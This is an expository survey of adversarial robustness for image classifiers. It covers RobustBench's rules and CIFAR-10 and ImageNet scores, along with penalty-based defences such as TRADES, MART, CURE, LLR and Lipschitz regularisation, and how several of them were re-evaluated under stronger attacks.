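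On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack broke many images that the gradient attacks had missed, a warning sign that the network needed stronger testing. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

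Adding a part to an already robust network has repeatedly raised its score, only for the gain to disappear under a better-fitted attack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues introduced, has three examples on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in a network's internal values, raised one network's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adapted attack, APGD with BPDA, reduced that to 73.10%. It raised another network's score from 71.07% to 72.08%, which the adapted attack reduced to 68.94%. A defence from 2021 attached a block based on differential equations to a network at 66.56% and scored 71.28%, but fell to 64.20% when the attack also used adversarial examples made for the original network. In all three cases, the altered network ended up with a lower score than the original. The originals may not have faced equally well-fitted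 attacks, so these results do not prove that the additions did harm. They do suggest that a gain of one or two points from an add-on is unproven until someone has attacked the add-on itself.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) addresses this problem from the start. Wang's add-on classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each class, some of which it computes from the network's initial predictions. A tiny change to the image can switch a prediction and make the output jump, so ordinary gradient attacks fail. Wang therefore supplements AutoAttack with attacks on several smoother stand-ins, including the original classifier. This is a much better test than AutoAttack alone, but Wang designed both the defence and the attack, so an attempt by someone else to break the defence would provide stronger evidence.

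### The rules of RobustBench

No standard attack works on every model, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models can enter. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, must give the same output every time for the same image, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions exclude most of the designs Athalye and colleagues broke. They also exclude some legitimate work, since adding randomness can help produce valid certificates. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests for such models appear.

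Each entry needs a public paper, and its designers must share the trained weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. The leaderboard lists clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest figure any attack has produced. It also marks models trained with extra data.

The budgets are fixed at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The ℓ2 budget is about three and a half times the 36/255 usual in work on certificates, so ℓ2 scores from the two kinds of work are not directly comparable. RobustBench ranks only upper bounds on robustness and does not measure lower bounds.

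### Scores from 2018 to 2026

The next table shows the main advances on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench. All the networks are WideResNets, a standard convolutional design, and their names give the depth in layers followed by the width multiplier. The TRADES network used a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

| Date | Network | Images added for training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
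|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 28-10, ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | 34-10, PGD training (Mądry) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 34-10, TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 28-10 | Extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 70-16 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 70-16 | Extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
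| 2023 | 70-16, modified | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which used a scaling law to balance network size against the amount of data. Its model was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. Progress has been slow throughout. One group claimed 68.7% in 2019, which was higher than any best known score before 2023.

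More data accounts for a large part of the rise. The best entry without added images, real or synthetic, scores 58.09%, which is 14 points above Mądry's network and almost 16 below the top entry. The networks also grew, so the table can't separate the effect of data from that of network size. Small differences deserve little weight, since the test set has 10,000 images and the step from 70.69% to 71.07% is a difference of 38 images.

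Clean accuracy has also recovered. Mądry's network was nearly eight points below the ordinary one in the table, and the leading network is only about one point below it. That comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without added images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, roughly six points above the leading network.

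ImageNet scores have risen faster. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a network with 63.4% clean accuracy. Its designers had reported 33.4%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) gives 56.3% for a large network, 2.8 points above earlier work. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang and Li, 2024) reports 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy, for a very large transformer trained on ImageNet and on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. That figure is Wang and Li's own, not a RobustBench ranking. It is close to the CIFAR-10 record, but the ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large, so the tasks are not necessarily equally hard.

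### What a score means for 100 images

Of 100 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, the leading network classifies about 94 correctly. AutoAttack then changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. People barely see the change, but it causes the network to misclassify about 20 more images, leaving about 74 correct.

Mądry's adversarially trained network classifies 87 of 100 unaltered images correctly. Under attack, it still gets 44 of those right and misclassifies the other 43. A network with ordinary training gets 95 right without an attack and none under attack. Wang and Li's ImageNet model gets 84 of 100 unaltered images right. Under an attack with half the perturbation budget, it still gets 71 of those right and misclassifies the other 13.

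Models probably can't reach perfect scores at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Average scores also don't show differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with an especially large drop for deer, although the differences tended to shrink as overall robustness rose.

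A better attack might still succeed on some of the 74 surviving images. For a few networks, a proof limits how many more images any attack could break. The most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. RobustBench also lists a CIFAR-10 network from the same line of work, with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proved at 8/255. A better attack could lower that network's score by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

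## Penalties on change around each training example

For a linear model, adversarial training has the same effect as changing the loss, because the worst perturbation lowers every margin by a fixed amount that depends only on the weights. For a neural network, it acts roughly as a penalty on how steeply the loss rises around each training example. Many researchers have therefore added such penalties directly, either alongside an adversarial search or in place of one. Some of these methods are among the strongest defences, but others scored well only until researchers tested them with stronger attacks.

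### Exact penalties in linear models

Take a linear classifier that computes the score w · x + b and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With the label y written as +1 or −1, the product y(w · x + b) is positive when the answer is right, and it serves as the margin here. An ℓ∞ attacker may move each input by up to ε and does the most damage by moving every input against its own weight. This gives

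worst margin = y(w · x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Suppose that w = (1, −2, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and the label is +1. The attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, so the margin falls by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.35. An example with a margin of 0.3 ends at −0.05, which is an error.

The ℓ1 norm appears because it is the dual norm of ℓ∞. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w · δ can take when δ has size at most 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so an ℓ2 attacker with the same ε would lower the margin by 0.1 · ‖w‖₂, or 0.23.

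The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise protects poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that zero-mean noise does not change the score on average. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂. For 3,072 weights of equal size, the worst-case shift is about 55 times as large.

Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out what this means for logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). Training on the worst perturbations minimises the average of

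log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))).

This resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the norm sits inside the loss function. With the weights above, the attack raises the loss of an example with margin 0.3 from 0.55 to 0.72, but adds only about 0.00002 for an example with margin 10. Weight decay with the same coefficient would add 0.35 in both cases. Unlike weight decay, the adversarial penalty therefore fades once the margin is large enough.

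In deep networks, weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more, because no single perturbation can do the most damage to every unit at once. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck above 5% error on the training images, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

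For linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the equivalent formula. If β is the vector of weights and δ the budget, the worst squared error on an example is

(|y − x · β| + δ‖β‖*)²,

where ‖β‖* is the dual norm of β. Under ℓ∞ attack this looks much like Lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the squared error and sets many weights to zero. Under ℓ2 attack it looks like ridge regression, which adds a squared ℓ2 penalty. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ adversarial training and Lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of the penalty varied. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, had also derived Lasso and ridge regression as special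 cases of adversarial training.

Adversarial training differs from ridge regression when the budget is very small or very large. With more weights than examples, many choices of weights fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training then gives the same solution for every budget up to a threshold, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Above a second threshold, the best weights are all zero, so the model's prediction doesn't depend on its input. Ridge regression shrinks the weights but doesn't make them all zero at any finite penalty. Mądry's smallest MNIST networks, which predicted one class for every image, may have failed for a similar reason.

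### The first-order approximation for networks

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss nearly is. Replacing the loss around x by its tangent gives

largest loss within the budget ≈ loss(x) + ε · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to x‖*.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) connects adversarial training to double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Double backpropagation penalises the size of the input gradient. For small ε, training half on clean images and half on ℓ2 adversarial examples amounts to penalising the ℓ2 norm of this gradient with weight ε/2. Goodfellow's half-and-half training on FGSM examples amounts to the same penalty with the ℓ1 norm.

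The approximation also refines Goodfellow's argument that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Networks usually start training with weights of typical size proportional to 1/√d, which keeps the signal about equally strong from layer to layer. The total effect of an ℓ∞ attack is then about d · ε/√d, or ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this √d growth holds for most widely used designs at the start of training. Doubling both the height and the width of an image should therefore double the damage from a given ℓ∞ budget. In their experiments, this dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and PGD training but weakened with stronger regularisation.

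They found that the average gradient size closely predicted a network's vulnerability, so the first-order term explains much of the problem. They also found that gradients behaved very differently on training and test images, and suspected that away from the training data a network reverts to the steepness it had before training. This matters for every method in this section because a penalty at the training examples directly controls the network only at those examples.

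The tangent approximates the loss poorly when the loss curves sharply within the budget. Suppose the loss has slope 1 in the attacker's direction and its slope increases at a rate of 200. At a distance of 0.003, the slope adds 0.003 to the loss and the curvature adds 0.0009. At 0.03, close to the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the slope adds 0.03 and the curvature adds 0.09, so the first-order estimate is only a quarter of the true increase. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms could dominate at a finite budget, though they saw little sign of this in their experiments. However, training can create the problem, as it did in Mądry's FGSM-trained networks, which resisted a single gradient step but not PGD.

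### TRADES

One way to avoid relying on the tangent is to search for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, and to penalise that change. TRADES does this. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can make the model get wrong, into

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

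Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Mądry's network has a natural error of 13% on CIFAR-10 and a boundary error, measured with AutoAttack, of 43%.

Both errors are counts of yes-or-no events, which gradient descent can't reduce directly, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth upper bound. For two classes with score f(x), the prediction is right if f(x) · y is positive, and a perturbation to x′ leaves it unchanged if f(x) · f(x′) is positive. Let φ be a loss that decreases from at least 1 at zero towards 0, such as log₂(1 + exp(−t)). The training objective is the average of

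φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ).

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the examples without using their labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that no bound of this kind could be tighter for every possible distribution of data and every classifier. This is a worst-case result, so the bound may still be loose for a particular dataset.

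With more than two classes, TRADES minimises

loss(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of D(F(x), F(x + δ)),

where β is 1/λ, and D measures how far the attacked prediction is from the clean one. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over classes of p · log(p/q), where p is a class's probability on the clean image and q its probability on the attacked one. If an attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-class problem, the divergence is 0.23. With β = 6, the penalty is 1.36, about thirteen times the clean loss of 0.105. PGD training would use only the loss on the attacked image, 0.51.

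TRADES searches with PGD, but first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the clean image. Without the noise, the search could not move from the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there. The theorem's bound no longer applies if the search misses the worst perturbation.

Raising β makes the network more robust and less accurate. The table gives results for a moderately sized network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, tested with 20 steps of PGD. The boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies.

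| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

The benefit of raising β diminishes quickly. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely drops over the same range of β, staying at 99.2% or higher.

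On the larger network that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES with β = 6 reached 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's model under the same attack. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES score by only 0.2 points. TRADES also won a 2018 competition against attacks that could see only the predicted labels, beating about 2,000 other submissions. AutoAttack later lowered its robust accuracy to 53.1%, and Rice and colleagues matched TRADES by stopping PGD training early. The penalty's main practical advantage may therefore be that β controls the balance between accuracy and robustness.

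Because the second term needs no labels, TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a version in which a network trained without attacks labels the extra images, and the penalty keeps predictions on attacked copies close to that network's predictions.

The control experiments in Zhang's paper show how much the search matters. An earlier method, which is close to TRADES without the search, penalised changes in the output under random Gaussian noise. It had 94.6% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy.

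### MART and adversarial logit pairing

The TRADES penalty treats all images alike, including those the network misclassifies. If the network classifies a truck as a cat, the penalty encourages it to predict "cat" throughout the neighbourhood, and only the clean loss counteracts this. To address this, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), introduced in 2020 by Wang, Zou and colleagues, applies the label loss to the attacked image, with an extra term that lowers the probability of the strongest wrong class. It also multiplies the divergence by 1 minus the correct class's probability on the clean image. The weight is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 0.8 when it is 0.2. Images classified correctly with high confidence therefore contribute little to the divergence term, but the label loss still trains the network to classify them correctly under attack. MART's reported robust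 accuracy on CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled images was 65.0%, which AutoAttack reduced to 56.3%.

Adversarial logit pairing fared much worse. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in 2018 as a way to scale adversarial training to ImageNet. A network's logits are its raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. The method trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images and adds a penalty on the distance between the two lists of logits,

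‖F(x) − F(x + δ)‖₂ / λ.

Adversarial logit pairing had a reported accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, against attacks that tried to push each image into a randomly chosen class. Earlier defences had reached only a few per cent in that setting. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the released model with many more PGD steps and cut its accuracy to 0.6%. They found that the loss around its inputs was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so attacks with few steps stopped at a poor local maximum.

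Logit pairing and TRADES penalise almost the same thing, so the form of the penalty can't explain why one failed and the other lost only a few points. The difference more likely comes from how each method searches for perturbations during training. Zhang and colleagues note that TRADES looks for the perturbation that maximises the penalty itself, whereas logit pairing takes its perturbation from an attack on the label loss. On ImageNet, that attack also targeted particular wrong classes rather than any misclassification. Such a weak search can allow gradient masking.

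### Penalties on slope, curvature and linearity

Other methods describe the shape that the loss should have near each example and penalise departures from it. The simplest adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient:

loss(x) + λ · ‖gradient of the loss at x‖².

These penalties were hard to compute at first, because updating the weights requires the derivative of a derivative. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), researchers had used approximations, such as penalising each layer separately. The paper introduced an efficient exact method. Lyu and Huang (2015) had already proposed a family of these penalties based on different norms in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. The second derivative still adds computation to each training step.

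The results depend heavily on who tested the penalty and how. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that it protected networks against adversarial examples made for other models, and that the resulting gradients were easier for people to interpret. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it helped even against attacks with many steps. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the Ross and Doshi-Velez method, PGD with a budget of 0.031 reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Its clean accuracy was 95.3%, the same as that of a network trained without a defence, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to constrain it much. A stronger penalty might have done better, so the 0% is evidence only against the setting they tested.

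A network can reduce even a strong penalty on its training images by making more confident predictions, without becoming more robust, because the penalty measures the slope of the loss rather than the slope of the scores. In logistic regression, the gradient's size is ‖w‖₂ times the probability assigned to the wrong class. An example with margin 1 and ‖w‖₂ = 1 has a gradient of size 0.27. Multiplying w by 10 raises the margin to 10 and shrinks the gradient to 0.0005, but the decision boundary does not move and the same perturbation still causes an error.

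CURE (curvature regularisation) penalises the bending of the loss that the tangent misses. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced it in 2018 after observing that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around the data. They asked whether reducing curvature directly would give the same robustness. Measuring curvature in every direction is too expensive, so CURE compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance away:

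‖gradient at (x + h · z) − gradient at x‖²,

where h is the distance and z is the direction of an FGSM step, scaled to length 1. If the loss is perfectly straight along z, the gradient does not change and the penalty is zero.

A wide network trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, without any adversarial examples in training. Mądry's wide network reached 87.3% and 45.8%. AutoAttack reduced the CURE network's score to 38.5%, a small enough drop to suggest that most of the robustness was real. Low curvature evidently explains much of what adversarial training achieves. But CURE checks only one direction and one distance per image, so the loss can still curve elsewhere. The penalty is also zero where the loss is linear but steep, and there a small perturbation still raises the loss sharply.

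Local linearity regularisation (LLR), which Qin, Martens and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with both problems. It searches the whole neighbourhood for the point where the tangent is most wrong:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · gradient at x|.

By the definition of γ, the loss at any allowed perturbation satisfies

loss(x + δ) ≤ loss(x) + |δ · gradient at x| + γ.

LLR adds γ to the training loss, together with the size of the linear term at the perturbation where the search found γ. Penalising γ makes the loss more linear around the training example, and penalising the linear term makes it flatter. LLR's reported robust accuracy was 47% on ImageNet at 4/255 and 52.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 networks with AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network trained with LLR was the only one whose score did not fall.

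In practice the inequality does not give a guarantee, because LLR estimates γ with a gradient search that may miss the point where the loss departs most from its linear approximation. A related penalty, GradAlign, compares the loss gradient's direction at an image and at a random nearby point, mainly to prevent the sudden loss of robustness that can occur in fast one-step adversarial training.

### A penalty on sampled neighbours

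In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) penalise local violations of a chosen Lipschitz constant L. Their classifier uses a network φ to turn an image into a short list of numbers, the embedding. It compares this embedding with the embedding of one typical image, or prototype, for each class, and chooses the class whose prototype is nearest. If the right prototype is at distance 2 and the nearest wrong one at distance 5, the embedding must move by at least 1.5, half the difference, before the answer can change. If φ amplifies distances by at most L around the image, the image itself must change by at least 1.5/L.

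To encourage a small L, the method adds Gaussian noise to each training image x to get a neighbour x′, and penalises

max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² − L² · ‖x′ − x‖²).

On MNIST, the full method kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.2, while all the networks trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. Mądry's network kept 89% at the larger budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the benefit was less consistent. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error, prototype classifiers with and without the penalty both failed at an average distance of 0.194.

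Khan and colleagues state that their training does not guarantee any Lipschitz constant. With L set to 0.032, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 violated the limit at the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the network stretched distances by a factor of 0.081 on average. Raising the weight of the penalty tenfold reduced the CIFAR-10 violations to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%.

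Even zero violations would be weak evidence, because random directions rarely include the worst one. Consider a linear map on 3,072 inputs that stretches one direction by a factor of 4.5 and maps every perpendicular direction to zero. A random change typically has only about 1/55 of its length along the stretched direction, so its typical stretch is 0.08, while an attacker can choose that direction and get the full 4.5. Goodfellow and colleagues identified the same weakness in noise training, and it is a reason to doubt robustness figures from three attacks with one random start each. The paper leaves testing with AutoAttack to future work.

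Khan and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments, their attack mistakenly maximised the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. This pulled the search away from adversarial examples and made the models look much more robust than they were. An attacker needs to maximise only the part of the loss that determines the prediction.

### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

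Raising β in TRADES lowers clean accuracy. The 2024 survey *Adversarial Training*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, lists such trade-offs among the field's four main challenges. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data and a perfect training algorithm.

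Their argument uses an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One input, the strong feature, equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other inputs, the weak features, is a small multiple of the label plus much larger random noise. In an example with 10,000 weak features, the multiple is 0.03 and the noise has standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum identifies the class 99.9% of the time because the noise largely cancels.

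An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from an average of +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. The weak features then point to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, hardly changes. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. One that adds up the weak features has almost perfect accuracy until an attack reduces it to almost zero.

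Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature matches the label with probability p, any classifier with a clean error of at most e has a robust accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, robust accuracy is at most 0.01 · 19, or 19%.

Zhang and colleagues give a starker example with a single input between 0 and 1, whose correct label alternates between two classes every ε. The perfect classifier has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%, the lowest robust error possible.

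Both examples are mathematically sound, but they rely on a perturbation budget large enough to change the evidence for the label. In Zhang's example, the perturbed input belongs to the other class, but the robust error still counts the original label as correct. Whether the usual budgets can change photographs this much is an empirical question. One reply is that image classes lie far enough apart for a classifier with a small local Lipschitz constant to be both accurate and robust.

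Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have both risen with more data and larger networks, which is also evidence against a tight limit at current levels. Zhao and colleagues also link the trade-off to insufficient training data. The TRADES table therefore describes one network and one training set, and more data or a larger network can improve both kinds of accuracy. For a given network and training set, though, a designer still has to choose between them.

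### The best norm to penalise as the budget grows

The choice of penalty matters more when data are scarce. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) studies linear classifiers trained on attacked examples with an explicit penalty on their weights. The attack already penalises the dual norm of the weights, but this effect fades on confidently classified examples. When there are fewer examples than input features, many different weights can also fit the attacked training set, and the explicit penalty influences which of them training selects.

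The theory assumes that inputs have independent Gaussian noise and that the numbers of examples and inputs grow together at a fixed ratio. In that limit, the clean and robust errors of the trained classifier depend on only three summary quantities, which can be computed without any training. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed with the predictions.

The penalty is the sum of |wᵢ|ʳ over all weights, where r = 2 gives ridge-style shrinkage and r = 1 favours a few large weights. Without an attack, r = 2 should work best on Gaussian data. Under ℓ∞ attack with as many examples as input dimensions, the best r moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the attack budget grew, so at intermediate budgets a value between the two beat both. The advantage of r = 1 was greatest with large budgets and few examples. When the robust error is split as in TRADES, this advantage comes from the boundary error, which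 vanished for r = 1 but not for the other penalties tested as the number of examples per input dimension approached zero.

Changing each input coordinate by up to ε can shift the score by as much as ε‖w‖₁, while the spread of scores across Gaussian inputs is proportional to ‖w‖₂. The share of inputs close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push across it therefore depends on the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and about 55 if 3,072 weights have equal magnitude. Penalising the ℓ1 norm favours concentrating the weight on fewer coordinates, which leaves fewer inputs vulnerable.

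Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that choices with an implicit regularising effect, such as the architecture and when to stop training, may also matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Their theorems cover only linear classifiers, and they leave nonlinear models to future work.

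## Adversarial training with a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant

Unlike a penalty at the training examples, a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant acts on the weights, so in principle it also restrains the network far from the training data. Added to adversarial training, it gives the objective

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ] + λ · log L̂(θ),

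where L̂(θ) is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training has to use an estimate because computing the exact constant is NP-hard. The usual choice is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per layer, so halving any layer's norm lowers the penalty by 0.69λ, however large the norm was.

### Power iteration and penalties on single layers

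Power iteration is the standard way to estimate a spectral norm without computing every singular value. It starts with a random vector v of length 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply v by W, then multiply the result by the transpose of W.
2. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.

The length of Wv is the current estimate. For example, if W triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and v starts as (0.6, 0.8), the first estimate is 1.84. Multiplying v by W and then by its transpose gives (5.4, 0.2), which rescales to (0.999, 0.037). The next estimate is 2.998, close to the true value of 3. Each round shrinks the second coordinate relative to the first by a factor of 36, the square of 3/0.5. Convergence is slower when the two largest singular values are close together. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a number slightly too small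 to serve as a strict upper bound.

Yoshida and Miyato (2017) used this method in *Spectral norm regularization for improving the generalizability of deep learning*. They added (λ/2) · Σₖ σ(Wₖ)² to the ordinary loss, where σ(Wₖ) is the spectral norm of layer k's weight matrix. Unlike weight decay, which shrinks every singular value of a matrix, this penalty shrinks only the largest, so a layer can keep many moderately strong directions. As the title suggests, they mainly wanted better accuracy on new data, not robustness.

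*Parseval Networks* keeps the rows of each weight matrix W close to orthonormal, which keeps all its singular values close to 1. After each training step it replaces W with (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, for a small β. This changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.1, a value of 1.2 falls to 1.15 and a value of 0.8 rises to 0.83. The rows are only approximately orthonormal, whereas some later networks use exactly orthogonal layers.

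Batch normalisation can make such controls meaningless. It divides each of its inputs by that input's standard deviation, so if training halves the weights of the layer before it, the standard deviation halves too and the output stays the same. A penalty on the weights alone can then fall while the network still computes the same function. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) compared four methods based on layer norms and found that only one took batch normalisation into account.

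### Penalties on the steepest point found

Finlay and colleagues avoided layer norms altogether. They started from the first-order result that one-step adversarial training adds ε times the average size of the loss gradient, and identified this term with total variation, a penalty that image-processing researchers use to remove noise from pictures. To the average they added the maximum:

average loss + ε · (average gradient size) + λ · (largest gradient size).

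The method uses a maximum because, by a theorem of Rademacher, a function's Lipschitz constant equals the largest size of its gradient over the whole input space. During training, the method takes the largest gradient in the current batch of images.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 34-layer network, under PGD attacks in each norm. Some versions pass the scores through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends. The adversarial training used a single step and an ℓ2 budget of only 0.01.

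| Training | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary + penalty | 80.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary + tanh | 76.0% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial | 86.5% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial + penalty | 87.5% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial + tanh | 87.3% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial + penalty + tanh | 87.9% | 36.2% |

The penalty made an undefended network much more robust to very small attacks, but improved adversarial training by only about one point. Nearly all the apparent robustness at 8/255 came from the tanh layer.

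That robustness is suspect because tanh never changes which score is highest, so a network with no other defence should not gain 27 points from it. Tanh is nearly flat at both ends, which shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, so gradient masking is a likely explanation for the gain. The paper's headline result, 21.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.5 without adversarial training, also depends on the tanh layer, since accuracy at that distance was zero with the penalty alone.

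*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) describes its robustness guarantees as verifiable. However, the largest gradient on a set of images is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and Finlay and colleagues concede that it can be a gross underestimate. For defence against attacks, they drop the maximum gradient and keep only the average.

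*CLIP* ("Cheap Lipschitz Training"), by Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), searches for inputs where the network's output changes steeply, rather than relying on the training data to contain them. It keeps a collection of input pairs and penalises the largest ratio ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ among them. Before each weight update, it moves both members of every pair by a gradient step that increases the ratio. It also raises the penalty weight λ while training accuracy is above a chosen target and lowers it otherwise. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, solutions to the ideal version of this objective approach the smoothest possible fit to the data as λ shrinks to zero, and a constant function as λ grows.

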